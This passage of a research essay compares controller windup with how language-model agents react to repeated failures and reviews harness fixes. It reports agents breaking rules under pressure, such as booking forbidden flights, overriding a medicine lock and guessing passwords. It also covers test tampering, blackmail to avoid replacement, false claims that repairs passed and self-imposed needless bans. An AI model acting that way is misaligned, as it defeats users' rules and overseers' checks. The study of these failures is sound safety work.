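| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.5 | 16.6 | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8 | 32.8 | 13.0 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6 | 32.2 | 10.4 | 24% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1 | 39.7 | 3.4 | 8% |

Rule-following fell in every model. Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline, because capable models make better excuses. The last column supports this less than the fall in points does. GPT-4o lost more points than Qwen3-8B, mainly because it started higher, but both lost about the same share of their rule-following.

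Asking the agent to check its own plan for violations before acting did not help. Under high pressure, GPT-4o followed 52.9% of the rules with this step and 54.5% without it. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 33.4% and 32.8%. These differences are too small to support Jiang and Tang's suggestion that reflection makes GPT-4o worse at following rules. Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions raised Qwen3-32B's figure to 40.9% but did not raise GPT-4o's, which was 51.1%. Shielding the planning model from urgent messages and raw error logs reduced the drop in rule-following under pressure in all three models tested.

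The main experiment measures how agents respond to a hard choice under urgency, but it doesn't test whether repeated failures change that response. In a typical task, an agent must get a traveller somewhere by a deadline that only a flight could meet, while a rule forbids flying. The researchers built this conflict into the task, so it exists from the first step, before any attempt has failed.

A smaller preliminary study by Jiang and Tang comes closer to testing this. It extended travel-planning runs to more than 50 steps and, in another version, made the tools return random errors. Agents met fewer of their constraints in both versions. But both changes also lengthen the context, and the study had no comparison with neutral text of the same length, so context length could explain at least part of the result.

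One of their examples suggests another role for failure. An agent has to reach Tokyo by 9:00 without flying. It finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late, then tries several alternatives, none of which meets the deadline. It then decides to book a flight as an exception. In the version without urgency, the agent runs the same searches but tells the user that no permitted route exists.

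Each failed search ruled out an option, until the agent knew that following the rule meant missing the deadline. After that, another failed search would give it no new information, whereas another error would still add to an integrator's total. This account could also explain why agents in PropensityBench needed so few failures. They learned from the first error that the backend was broken, and after that mostly the stated consequences of not finishing changed.

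### A "desperate" pattern inside the model

All of these experiments infer the effect of failure from what agents do. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and recorded its activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result was a pattern characteristic of that emotion, called an emotion vector.

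These patterns respond to meaning, not just emotional words. When a user reports taking a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" strengthens as the stated dose becomes dangerous, with the rest of the message unchanged. The researchers stress that these patterns don't show that the model feels anything.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the same study, describes a programming task in which Claude has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a time limit that no general solution can meet. The "desperate" pattern is weak during the first attempt, grows after each failed test and peaks when the model considers cheating. Claude then uses a mathematical property shared by all the test lists to write a shortcut that passes the tests but fails on other lists. The pattern subsides once the tests pass.

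To test whether the pattern affects behaviour, the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened it, a technique called steering. Across a set of similar coding tasks, the model cheated more when they strengthened "desperate" and less when they strengthened "calm". In another test, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 22% of cases without steering, more often when they strengthened "desperate", and less often when they strengthened "calm".

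The model's text does not reliably show this. Weakening "calm" led to cheating with outbursts in capital letters, but strengthening "desperate" raised cheating just as much, sometimes with reasoning that read as composed and methodical. A harness that checked only for agitation in the agent's messages would miss those cases.

The pattern grew after each failed test, as a running sum would. But it subsided when the tests passed, while all the failed attempts were still in the context, whereas a wound-up sum takes time to run down. This suggests that the pattern reflects the current situation more than a total of past failures, though the evidence is a single illustrated run. Steering shows that the pattern can cause cheating, but not how much of the cheating in ordinary runs comes from failures that strengthen it.

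### Where the memory of failure is

Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity, which would have been the closest equivalent of a controller's running sum. The emotion patterns are local and represent the emotion relevant to the passage the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the patterns track the character's fear and may return to reflecting Claude's own situation when the story ends.

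Earlier text can still affect later behaviour. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on any earlier part of the context as they produce each new word. In one test, a user says that a marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" pattern remains stronger during the shared description if the marriage has been going well, and the difference is large again just before the model replies. The model carries this information forward from one word at the beginning, without needing a separate emotional state to store it.

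This means that an agent's memory of failure is in its context. Earlier attempts affect the next action because the model can refer back to their text and to the internal representations it has computed for that text. These results give no evidence of a second running sum inside the model that would remain if the harness removed the failed attempts. A summary that mentions the failures, a retry counter or an urgent reprompt could still preserve their effect by putting information about them back into the context.

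## Does the excess continue after the obstacle is removed?

Windup causes harm after the obstacle is removed, and the longer the controller was blocked, the longer the excess lasts. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an overnight heating simulation in which back-calculation cut the overshoot after the restart from more than 6 °C to less than 0.5 °C.

An agent that guesses a password while its permitted tool is failing may just be using the only option left. It would show windup if it continued the extra effort or rule-breaking after the tool worked again, and did so for longer after a longer blockage. No published experiment appears to have tested this by blocking agents for different numbers of attempts, restoring the tool and comparing what they did next. PropensityBench can't test it because its permitted tool never recovers. The ALFWorld runs with inserted failures resemble a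 case where the obstacle is removed, since the tasks remained solvable, but Wang and colleagues measured the loss of success rather than excess action.

An excess that persists after the obstacle is removed could have a cause other than windup. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a server whose queue fills during a short surge of requests. Retries then keep the queue full for more than 600 seconds after the surge ends. Because new retries keep arriving, the queue does not necessarily shrink as the accumulated error in a controller does.

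### Faults that clear after one or two calls

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, planted faults in 102 software-repair tasks and gave eight models up to 80 steps per task. Some faults, such as a source folder the agent could not write to, lasted the whole run. Two cleared by themselves. In one, a call to the version-control program Git failed once, and in the other the agent's sandbox rejected two calls and then worked normally. Unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests.

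| Condition | Bugs repaired | Runs stopped at the limit | Runs with an unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 60.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Temporary fault | 60.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Lasting barrier | – | 33.5% | 3.8% |

The temporary faults left no measurable excess in 1,632 runs, but they were too short to be a good test. In the worked example, two blocked steps would cause only 0.8 extra steps, which would be hard to detect in an agent run of dozens of steps. Another weakness of short faults is that an agent that retries indiscriminately looks robust if the fault clears on the next call (*Bench2Robust*, 2026).

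### Restoring the environment after a request for help

A second experiment by Chen and colleagues includes runs in which the obstacle is actually removed, after a longer blockage. Qwen3-Coder-30B worked on 102 other repair tasks under five lasting faults. If it asked for human help, a script removed the fault, and the agent continued with its saved work, its history and the rest of its 80 steps.

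The agent resumed work in 300 runs and produced a correct repair in 150 of them. It also solved about 50% of tasks in runs without a fault, so the failures in its history did not visibly reduce its success. In one resumed run, the agent asked for help again without a new obstacle. It claimed without adequate evidence that its repair had passed the tests in about 12% of resumed runs and 9% of fault-free runs, a difference that could easily be chance.

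The resumed runs contained no detected unsafe requests, but this model had also made none under lasting barriers in the first experiment, so it is a poor subject for testing whether rule-breaking continues after a barrier is removed. Chen and colleagues removed the barrier only in runs where the agent had stopped and asked them to, and those may be the runs least prone to excess. They also did not vary how long the barrier lasted, so the experiment can't show whether a longer one has a larger effect.

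### A signal that rises with failure and falls after cheating

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a trace of accumulated failure inside three open models. They had each model write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, then took the difference in its average internal activity between the two kinds of story. They call this difference "task badness".

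The researchers then showed the models a failed test report and a sentence stating how many times the fix had failed. The signal rose with the stated number until about ten failures and then levelled off. Changing the test's duration in seconds, which appeared in the same text, had no comparable effect.

On impossible coding tasks, the signal in Qwen3.6-27B rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall strength of the model's activity during the ten turns before it tampered with the tests. The signal peaked at 6.5% just after the tampering, then fell to an average of 0.8% over the last three turns of the run, close to its level on solvable tasks. In runs without cheating, it was still 5.6% at the end.

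The signal therefore fell even though the failures had happened earlier in the same run, much as Claude's "desperate" pattern subsided once its tests passed. This is evidence against the signal being a running total that takes many successes to bring down. However, the agent had removed the obstacle itself by cheating, and the result may differ when someone else restores a tool. Gemma-4-31B's runs ended too soon after cheating to show whether its signal would fall.

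A lag does appear when the harness itself stores a running quantity. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent with an explicit mood variable that carries over from turn to turn. The lag, measured as the area between the mood's downward and upward paths, was zero without the stored variable, 6.85 with moderate inertia and 21.19 with high inertia. This lag follows from the variable's formula, so it doesn't show that a language model would lag without the variable.

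### Agents that avoid a tool that works again

Failure can also leave an agent doing too little. Learned helplessness is psychologists' term for passivity that begins under uncontrollable conditions and continues once control is possible (*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, 2025).

A few agents gave up in this way in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues. When the agents had a tool for requesting human help, 10 of 816 runs with the two-call sandbox fault ended with the agent asking for help, although the sandbox would have worked at the next call. None of the ten submitted a repair. Nine were runs of GPT-5.6 Terra, all among the 15 in which its file editor failed first. It never gave up in the 87 runs in which its command line failed first.

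*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) studied longer outages. Four models handled scheduling requests with three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which worked reliably at any time. Without warning to the models, group A worked for 15 turns, failed for 25 or 50, and then worked again. The table shows the percentage of turns after group A's recovery in which the agent called no group A tool.

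| Situation | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A returns after 25 turns | 0 | 25 | 17 | 0 |
| Group A returns after 50 turns | 0 | 28 | 29 | 1 |
| Group B keeps working (no change) | 0 | 6 | 19 | 2 |

Avoidance didn't increase consistently with the length of the outage. Doubling the outage from 25 to 50 turns made almost no difference for three models. Gemini avoided group A more often after the 50-turn outage than after the 25-turn one, but it avoided group B in about 40% of turns after an outage of only 25 turns.

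GPT-5.5 often called several groups in the same turn, so it could detect that one had recovered. DeepSeek tended to pick one group early and stay with it, whether or not it worked. Some DeepSeek runs may have hardly called group A during the outage. If so, those runs neglected A later because they had settled on another group, not because A had failed.

An agent can also write its avoidance into its notes. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 played a gem-combining game several times, with instructions that changed between games. After one combination, jade with opal, produced worthless slag, the instructions for the fifth game prohibited all higher-level combinations, including those it had not tested. Its score stayed at 83 for the last three games. Clearing the failed attempt from the context would not help if a rule like this remained.

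### Escalation of commitment

People sometimes put more money into a failing project because they have already invested in it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and economists call the underlying mistake the sunk-cost fallacy. Escalation resembles windup because past investment influences a decision that should depend on present conditions.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini with a classic investment task. Either the model or a predecessor put $10 million into one of two company divisions. The model then learned how that division had performed over five years and divided another $20 million between the two. After poor results, it gave the original division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first choice itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, it gave about $14 million in both cases.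 People, by contrast, tend to invest most in a failing division when they chose it themselves.

The result changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They escalated in 99.2% of cases when they were equals and in 46.2% when one advised the other. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's overall average for the share of money doesn't match its averages for the two groups.

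In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had supported a failing division for over 20 years. It gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. But the executive also owned stock options tied to the division, feared for his job and had a child's tuition to pay. Those present incentives could explain the choice even if past investment had no effect, and Barkett and colleagues did not test the same character without the history.

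Other results vary by model. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any of 12 conditions, with 160 responses in each. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), the effect ranged from 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 15.0 for Claude Opus 5. A control that added only general workload had no effect in any of these models, so extra work alone doesn't explain the result.

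Models may also persist without weighing past losses. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes a game in which two options had the same chance of reward. When their replies had little randomness, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched options after only 3% of losses.

Even a strong sunk-cost effect in these investment tasks would not establish windup. The failing division never recovers, so the tasks can't be used to test whether excess investment continues after recovery.

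### A release test

A direct test needs a task with plenty of work left after the release, a permitted tool that the experimenter can switch off, and a forbidden tool that would also do the job. It could go as follows:

1. Run the agent until it first needs the permitted tool, and save that state.
2. From the saved state, make the tool fail 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 times with the same error message. Send an urgent reprompt after each failure, then restore the tool without announcing it.
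3. Record how long the agent takes to call the restored tool.
4. After that first success, count unnecessary retries, workarounds, forbidden calls and computing costs at each step. Subtract the averages for agents that were never blocked.
5. Continue until the difference is no larger than the normal variation between unblocked runs.

The third step is necessary because an agent has to try the tool to learn that it works, whereas a thermostat's sensor registers a change by itself. An agent that keeps using workarounds because it still believes the tool is broken has outdated information, not windup. Outdated beliefs are common. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), some commands stopped working during a task, and Claude Sonnet 5 still issued an average of 2.33 of those commands per task.

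The last step can follow *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which compares each run containing a fault with a clean run by the same model and uses two clean runs to measure ordinary variation.

Many agents would stop before their twentieth failure, leaving only the most persistent ones in the twenty-failure group. To avoid this bias, the experimenter could write the failed calls into the history, as Wang and colleagues did. Because forbidden calls are rare, the test would also need about 370 runs for each length of blockage to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6% in the share of runs with a forbidden call.

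Three control groups would help identify the cause of any excess:

- **Neutral text of equal length** replaces the failures. If the excess remains, the length of the context is causing it. This group also allows for information that the harness discards when the context gets too long. Such losses can be lasting: in *CrystalMem* (2026), four memory systems regained only 71–89% of their earlier performance after their storage was cut to a quarter and then restored.
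- **The same failures without urgent reprompts** show how much of the excess comes from pressure.
- **A cleared history** removes the failures and reprompts at the release but keeps the agent's completed work. An excess that remains must come from something else, such as a retry counter or a saved note.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models did worst when the harness deleted a failed call and let them start again, because the same context led to the same call. In a release test, that repeated call would succeed, so clearing the history could look more useful than it would be with a tool that is still broken.

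### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the expected excess after the agent's first successful call. The windup numbers come from the worked example and illustrate only the shape of the curve, since nobody knows how steep it would be for an agent.

| Explanation | Extra steps after 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 failures | With neutral text instead |
|---|---|---|
| Windup | 0, 0.8, 2, 4, 8 | No excess |
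| Windup with a limit at ten failures | 0, 0.8, 2, 4, 4 | No excess |
| Reaction to the latest message | None, because the latest message reports a success | No excess |
| Self-reinforcing error | More after more mistakes by the agent, and possibly without end | No excess |
| Context length | More after longer histories, without running down | Same excess |
| Outdated belief | None, but a delay before the first successful call | No delay |
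| Learned avoidance | Too few calls to the restored tool, especially after long blockages | No avoidance |

The second row shows the pattern we would expect if the "task badness" signal controlled behaviour and ran down slowly after a release. Comparing 10 failures with 20 would distinguish this pattern from windup without a limit.

The test depends on later successes as well as the number of failures. If the excess grows with the length of the blockage but later successes don't reduce it, failures accumulate without unwinding.

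## Does limiting the failure history help?

The harness rebuilds the model's context before every call, so it can leave failures out. When Wang and colleagues deleted failed turns from ALFWorld histories, success rose, though part of the gain may have come from shortening the text or breaking the agent out of a loop. A permanent rule for limiting the history could work like clamping, which limits the running sum of errors, or like conditional integration, which adds only some errors to that sum.

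### Keeping only recent turns

The simplest bound is a sliding window, where the harness keeps only the last N turns. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3 12B on their running-sum task, and the model stayed accurate for longer as the window got smaller. Asking the model several times at each turn and taking the most common answer helped only slightly.

They attribute the improvement to the model seeing fewer of its own mistakes when the window is small. But a small window also shortens the context, and in their main experiment the smaller models lost accuracy on long histories even when every earlier answer was correct. The window test therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing mistakes.

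The task also suits a sliding window unusually well, because the model needs only the previous total, the new word and the dictionary to compute the next total. Sinha and colleagues warn that a fixed window works only when a task has no long-range dependencies. At turn 60, a coding agent may need a file name it found at turn 4, which a 20-turn window would have dropped.

*Protocol-Preserving Context Trimming for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes such losses in longer tasks. Trimming by age was especially likely to lose instructions and the order of events. Choosing old text by its similarity to the current step reduced this risk, but could miss a rare but important identifier. Summaries worked better, although they could turn exact values into approximate descriptions. Explicitly protecting the values that later actions depend on led to fewer of these failures.

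A sliding window only loosely resembles clamping. The clamp in the worked example holds the sum at 10, exactly the value that keeps the actuator at full output, whereas a window limits the amount of text regardless of its content. If an agent is blocked for 20 turns and the window holds ten, the agent sees ten failures and none of its earlier progress. But the failures stop influencing the agent ten turns after the release, when the last of them leaves the window.

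Limiting the number of failures kept in the history, rather than the number of turns, is closer to clamping. *Feedback That Backfires* gives a reason to set that limit low. One of its tests measured how likely two very small models, with 135 million and 500 million parameters, were to repeat a failed tool call. Recording the same failed call twice instead of once typically multiplied that probability by 28, and a third copy roughly doubled it. A harness that kept only one copy of each failed call would avoid this increase.

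This result looks more like accumulation than the ALFWorld result, in which three failures caused about as much extra loss as one. The results may differ because the experiments measured different things. The probability of writing one particular call can rise greatly from a very low level with little effect on whether the agent completes its task.

### Caps on retries, turns and spending

Many harnesses cap an agent's retries, turns or spending. These caps stop the loop but don't change what it has stored. Suppose an operator switches off the controller in the worked example at step 20, when the sum is 30, and switches it back on after the setpoint has fallen. If the controller kept its sum, the output still comes down eight steps late. Similarly, if a harness stops an agent after 20 failed calls and the user types "continue", the next prompt still contains all 20.

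A low cap can limit the build-up indirectly. After five blocked steps, the controller's sum is 15, which causes a delay of only two steps. But the agent also stops working, so it can't use a tool that recovers at step six.

The main frameworks for building agents already provide ways to limit an agent's loop. LangChain has a maximum number of iterations and warns that disabling this limit may cause infinite loops. OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen have similar limits or stopping conditions.

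*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that analyses an agent's source code without running it. The program looks for loops that could keep calling models or tools, or keep adding to stored data, with no effective limit. It reported 74 cases in 6,549 Python projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

That is 0.7% of the projects, but the true share is probably higher. When the researchers checked the results of two other detection methods on 264 of the projects, they found seven more cases their program had missed. They also excluded agents that make no progress for reasons the code alone doesn't reveal. An agent that repeats the same failing command for all 50 of its permitted turns would not count, because the loop does end.

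The most common patterns were retries without a limit (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14). In 19 cases the loop could also fill the context window, because each pass added messages or other data.

In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, whenever the model returned an empty reply, the code added the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and called the model again. The code did not limit the number of attempts, so repeated failures could keep adding the same message to the context. In another project, Bisheng, the loop ended only when the model stopped asking for web searches, so the stopping condition depended on the model it was supposed to limit.

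Caps can also be in the wrong place. If a nested agent is limited to ten turns, but an outer loop can send its work back any number of times, the total number of turns is unlimited. Hou and colleagues recommend caps and timeouts for retries, a limit on turns or steps, and a limit on the size of the message history. Of these, only the size limit resembles clamping, because it restricts what the loop carries forward.

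### Capping the urgency of reprompts

When the harness writes the reprompts, ordinary code can limit their urgency the way a clamp limits a sum. The harness could send the same neutral sentence after every failure, or send one message and then end the run.

The risks calculated earlier from PropensityBench give an idea of what stopping early might achieve. The table compares the share of runs with misuse after one pressure message and after all 12.

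| Model | After one message | After 12 messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 79% |

Stopping after one message would help Gemini 2.5 Pro least, because it had already used the forbidden tool in 37% of runs before any message arrived. These reductions come from ending the run, so they don't show what gentler wording would do.

There is little evidence on wording. In the train-travel example from Jiang and Tang, after the same failed searches, the agent booked a forbidden flight when the request was urgent and refused to book it when the request was not. This is a single pair of runs, chosen as an illustration.

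Urgency in a user's messages is harder to cap because it often comes with facts. In another example from Jiang and Tang, an agent controls a medicine cabinet at a remote research station and may open it only for a doctor with biometric identification. A user reports that the doctor is unconscious and a colleague has severe sepsis, and the agent refuses to open it. The user adds that a blizzard rules out rescue for 48 hours, and the agent refuses again. When the user sends readings that show the patient going into shock, the agent overrides the lock.

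The readings increase the pressure, but they are also medical information that anyone deciding what to do would need. Clamping in a controller doesn't remove needed information, because the part of the sum it removes could not have changed the saturated actuator's output.

### Filtering out uninformative failures

The agent counterpart of conditional integration is a filter that decides which failures enter the history:

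if a failure repeats an earlier one or comes from a known outage, leave the history as it is; otherwise, add the failure.

A controller tests its condition by comparing numbers. A harness can detect identical error messages just as easily, but it has to interpret text to decide whether two different messages contain the same lesson. *ACR* (2026), a method for rewriting long conversation histories, uses a language model for this. The model must remove sequences of three or more similar failed actions, repeated searches of empty places, and detours that lead back to the same state. It must keep discoveries and constraints, even if they come from a failed attempt. Under these rules, the model could remove 20 copies of "permission denied" but would keep a message explaining that installation needs an administrator's approval.

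Unlike conditional integration, this filter works after the failures have entered the history. It also depends on a model's judgement, so it can delete something useful.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PruneTIR*, avoid much of this interpretation by letting the outcome decide. Their method is for models that solve maths problems with the help of a Python interpreter:

1. When a tool call fails, the error stays in the context and the model has two more turns to fix it.
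2. If a later call runs without an error, the harness deletes the failed calls and their error messages and keeps the working call.
3. If both extra turns fail, the harness deletes all the failed calls and lets the model try again from the point before the first one.
4. After two such restarts in a row, the harness tells the model to reason without the tool for a while.

The second step gives the agent loop a way for success to cancel earlier failures, which it otherwise lacks. One working call removes all the failures that led up to it at once, so there is no excess to unwind gradually.

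The table gives the percentage of problems solved without and with PruneTIR, averaged over 32 runs. BeyondAIME is another set of hard maths problems, and ReTool-32B is a model trained to use Python.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 → 72.7 | 51.9 → 60.9 | 31.0 → 35.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.7 → 76.0 | 60.4 → 66.4 | 38.1 → 41.0 |
| ReTool-32B | 67.0 → 69.7 | 49.3 → 56.7 | 31.4 → 32.6 |

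Accuracy improved in every case. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B also used 4.2 tool calls per problem instead of 7.7. The improvement for ReTool-32B is less certain, because its two AIME baselines come from previously published results and the test conditions may have differed. ReTool-32B gained only 1.2 points on BeyondAIME, where the researchers measured the baseline themselves.

The procedure combines deleting errors, making fresh attempts and taking breaks from the tool, so deletion may account for only part of these gains.

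### Shielding the planner from pressure

Jiang and Tang tested a different filter, which they call pressure isolation. It divides each step between two model calls. The first reads the user's messages and the raw error logs, removes emotional language, and condenses the tool problems into a summary of the current state. The second receives only the objective and this summary, and plans the next action.

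The table shows the average percentage of applicable rules that the agents followed, and how often they achieved their goal under high pressure.

| Model | Isolation | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Fall in points | Goal achieved, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 69.2 | 46.8 | 22.4 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 68.3 | 55.8 | 12.5 | 62.0 |
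| GPT-4o | No | 71.1 | 54.5 | 16.6 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 70.7 | 56.1 | 14.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 45.8 | 32.8 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 40.1 | 35.4 | 4.7 | 12.2 |

With isolation, the fall in rule-following shrank in all three models, but a lower starting value can also shrink the fall. For Qwen3-32B, it shrank by 8.3 points, 5.7 of which came from the model following fewer rules under low pressure than it did without isolation. Rule-following under high pressure improved by 2.6 points. Repeating the rules in the instructions helped this model more.

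Limiting the failure history clearly helped only Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rule-following rose 9 points under high pressure and fell less than a point under low pressure. GPT-4o gained only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

GPT-4o also achieved its goal less often with isolation. That isn't necessarily a disadvantage, because a goal counted as achieved even if the agent broke a rule to reach it. For tasks that were impossible within the rules, a justified refusal counted as success.

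The experiment can't separate the effect of failures from the effect of urgency, because the first call filters both. Testing one version that removes only the emotional language and another that condenses only the error logs would show which change helped Gemini.

### The cost of forgetting

An agent can learn from a failure that a prerequisite is missing or that an operation isn't available. If it loses this information, it may make the same mistake again. Reflexion, a 2023 method, made use of failures by adding an explicit critique of what had gone wrong to the agent's record. *Feedback That Backfires* also cites MINT, an earlier evaluation, which found that feedback from tools and feedback in ordinary language help overall.

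*Feedback That Backfires* measured repetition and success. Its agent, Qwen2.5-0.5B, worked on 24 simulated office tasks, such as finding a contact or setting a reminder, with at most six steps per task. The model always chose the most likely next token. The table compares six ways of handling a failed call.

| Treatment of a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
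|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Keep both and tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Delete both | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Replace both with a short description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keep both and block exact repeats | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Use the description and block exact repeats | 7% | 4% | 33% |

Deletion caused by far the most repetition, because it restored the context that had led to the failed call.

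The controller that freezes its sum whenever its command is at the limit gets stuck in a similar way, because it leaves out the errors that would lower the command. Checking the sign of the error fixes this. Deleting every failure from the agent's history also removes information that could have changed its next action. The agent needs a record that keeps what was learned from a failure without encouraging it to repeat the failure.

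The study tested which part of the record encourages repetition by giving models the same call followed by an error message, a success message or a bare acknowledgement. About 83% of the increase in the probability of repetition came from the presence of the call itself, regardless of the message after it. Shortening the error message to a single category, or adding a hint about the correct call, made no clear difference. A better record would therefore be a note such as "the calendar entry failed because the date was badly formatted", without the text of the failed call.

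But less repetition did not lead to more success. The difference between 42% and 33% is only two of the 24 tasks. About 18% of this small model's actions were prose where the harness expected a tool call, and no change to the failure history corrects that. Only the instruction not to repeat failed calls clearly raised success, with the model solving four more tasks. The instruction's effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance, so it probably helped in some other way.

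These results conflict with Yang's theorem that clearing the context before a retry is "always beneficial". Yang calculates that doing so would let the coding agent Verdent solve 21% more tasks within three attempts. The proof assumes that every fresh attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. But if an agent always chooses the most likely token and its environment doesn't change, a fresh attempt repeats the first exactly. An agent that solves 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt would then still have solved 76.1% after three, less than the 81.2% that Verdent reached.

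PruneTIR also deletes failures, and it improved accuracy. Its models' outputs were sampled with considerable randomness, so a new attempt could differ from the last one. The harness also kept each error in context for up to two turns before deleting it, so the models could use the information. The models had at least 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.5 billion in the other study. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

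The tendency to copy a failed call gets weaker in larger models. A line through the results for the six models in *Feedback That Backfires* puts this tendency at zero at about 38 billion parameters. That is a poor prediction, because the largest of the six has only 1.7 billion parameters and leaving out a single model moves the estimate anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. If the trend continues, deleting failures helps large models less and could still lose the information in those failures.

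### Training agents to fail less often

Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent failures through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. If only success is rewarded, an attempt with ten invalid actions earns the same reward as one with none and the same final result.

Their method, Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping (TFAS), adds a measure of how cleanly the agent worked:

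validity = tool calls that ran ÷ all tool calls.

TFAS compares each attempt's success with the average for the same task, and does the same for its validity. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation puts the two on the same scale. The training signal is then

(1 − w) × relative success + w × relative validity,

where w is the weight given to validity. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.17 for ALFWorld and 0.5 elsewhere. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail. Relative success is then zero for each of them, so training on success alone teaches the model nothing. TFAS still favours an attempt in which nine of ten calls ran over one in which only five did.

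The table compares TFAS with training on success alone. ReTool here is a test in which agents solve competition maths problems with Python, and OpenThinkImg is one in which they answer questions about charts. Error token density is again the share of the history taken up by failures.

| Test | Model size | Tasks solved (%) | Error token density (%) | Runs with an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
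| ReTool | 4B | 50.4 → 54.7 | 1.8 → 0.9 | 41.4 → 34.6 |
| ReTool | 8B | 55.1 → 58.4 | 0.8 → 0.6 | 38.4 → 28.5 |
| OpenThinkImg | 4B | 44.3 → 49.3 | 3.4 → 1.5 | 7.1 → 3.8 |
| OpenThinkImg | 8B | 49.2 → 52.9 | 1.1 → 0.8 | 12.6 → 2.2 |
| ALFWorld | 4B | 17.8 → 24.3 | 23.7 → 10.1 | 84.2 → 64.1 |
| ALFWorld | 8B | 31.2 → 41.2 | 8.7 → 2.8 | 18.3 → 15.8 |

TFAS improved all three measures in every setting. Wang and colleagues repeated the ALFWorld training and evaluation three times. The average gains were 6.7 points for the smaller model and 10.2 for the larger one, close to those in the table.

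The settings with the largest relative drop in error token density also had the largest gains in success. Wang and colleagues see this as consistent with retained failures being harmful. But the cleaner history can't explain most of the improvement. In ReTool, the 8B model's error token density fell by only about 0.2 percentage points, while its success rate rose by 3.3. A simpler method that added validity directly to the reward raised the 4B model's success in ALFWorld from 17.8% to 20.9%, even though its error token density rose from 23.7% to 36.1%. More likely, TFAS teaches the agents to choose better actions, which produces both fewer errors and more successes.

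TFAS makes errors less frequent, while anti-windup limits what accumulates when errors persist, so TFAS is not a form of anti-windup. If the error in the worked example were 1 instead of 2 during the blocked period, the sum would grow half as fast, and 20 blocked steps would delay the recovery by four steps instead of eight. After 40 blocked steps, the delay would be eight steps again, whereas a clamp keeps it at zero however long the block lasts.

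An agent trained with TFAS should send fewer badly formed requests. But if a server is down, even a correct request fails, and the harness adds that failure to the context like any other.

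## Does it help to tell an agent what was possible, or to restart it?

Back-calculation corrects a controller's running sum using the difference between the command it issued and the command the actuator could carry out. An agent's commands are text, so a harness can't subtract one from the other, but it can report what an action achieved and what is still possible. A more drastic remedy is to reset the running sum, which for an agent means clearing the context and starting again.

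### What a harness can report

Suppose an agent has to install version 2.4 of an online shop on servers in Europe, Asia and America by this evening. It updates Europe and Asia, but the deployment service for America returns the error "503 Service Unavailable". A helpful harness would pass on this message and also report which action failed, whether a retry can succeed and which goals can still be met.

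| Stage | Report from the harness | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The first call fails | America still runs version 2.3; the outage may be short | Retry a few times, with pauses |
| The retries fail, and the provider announces repairs until tomorrow | No retry can succeed today; Europe and Asia are finished | Propose a smaller goal: leave America on 2.3 tonight |
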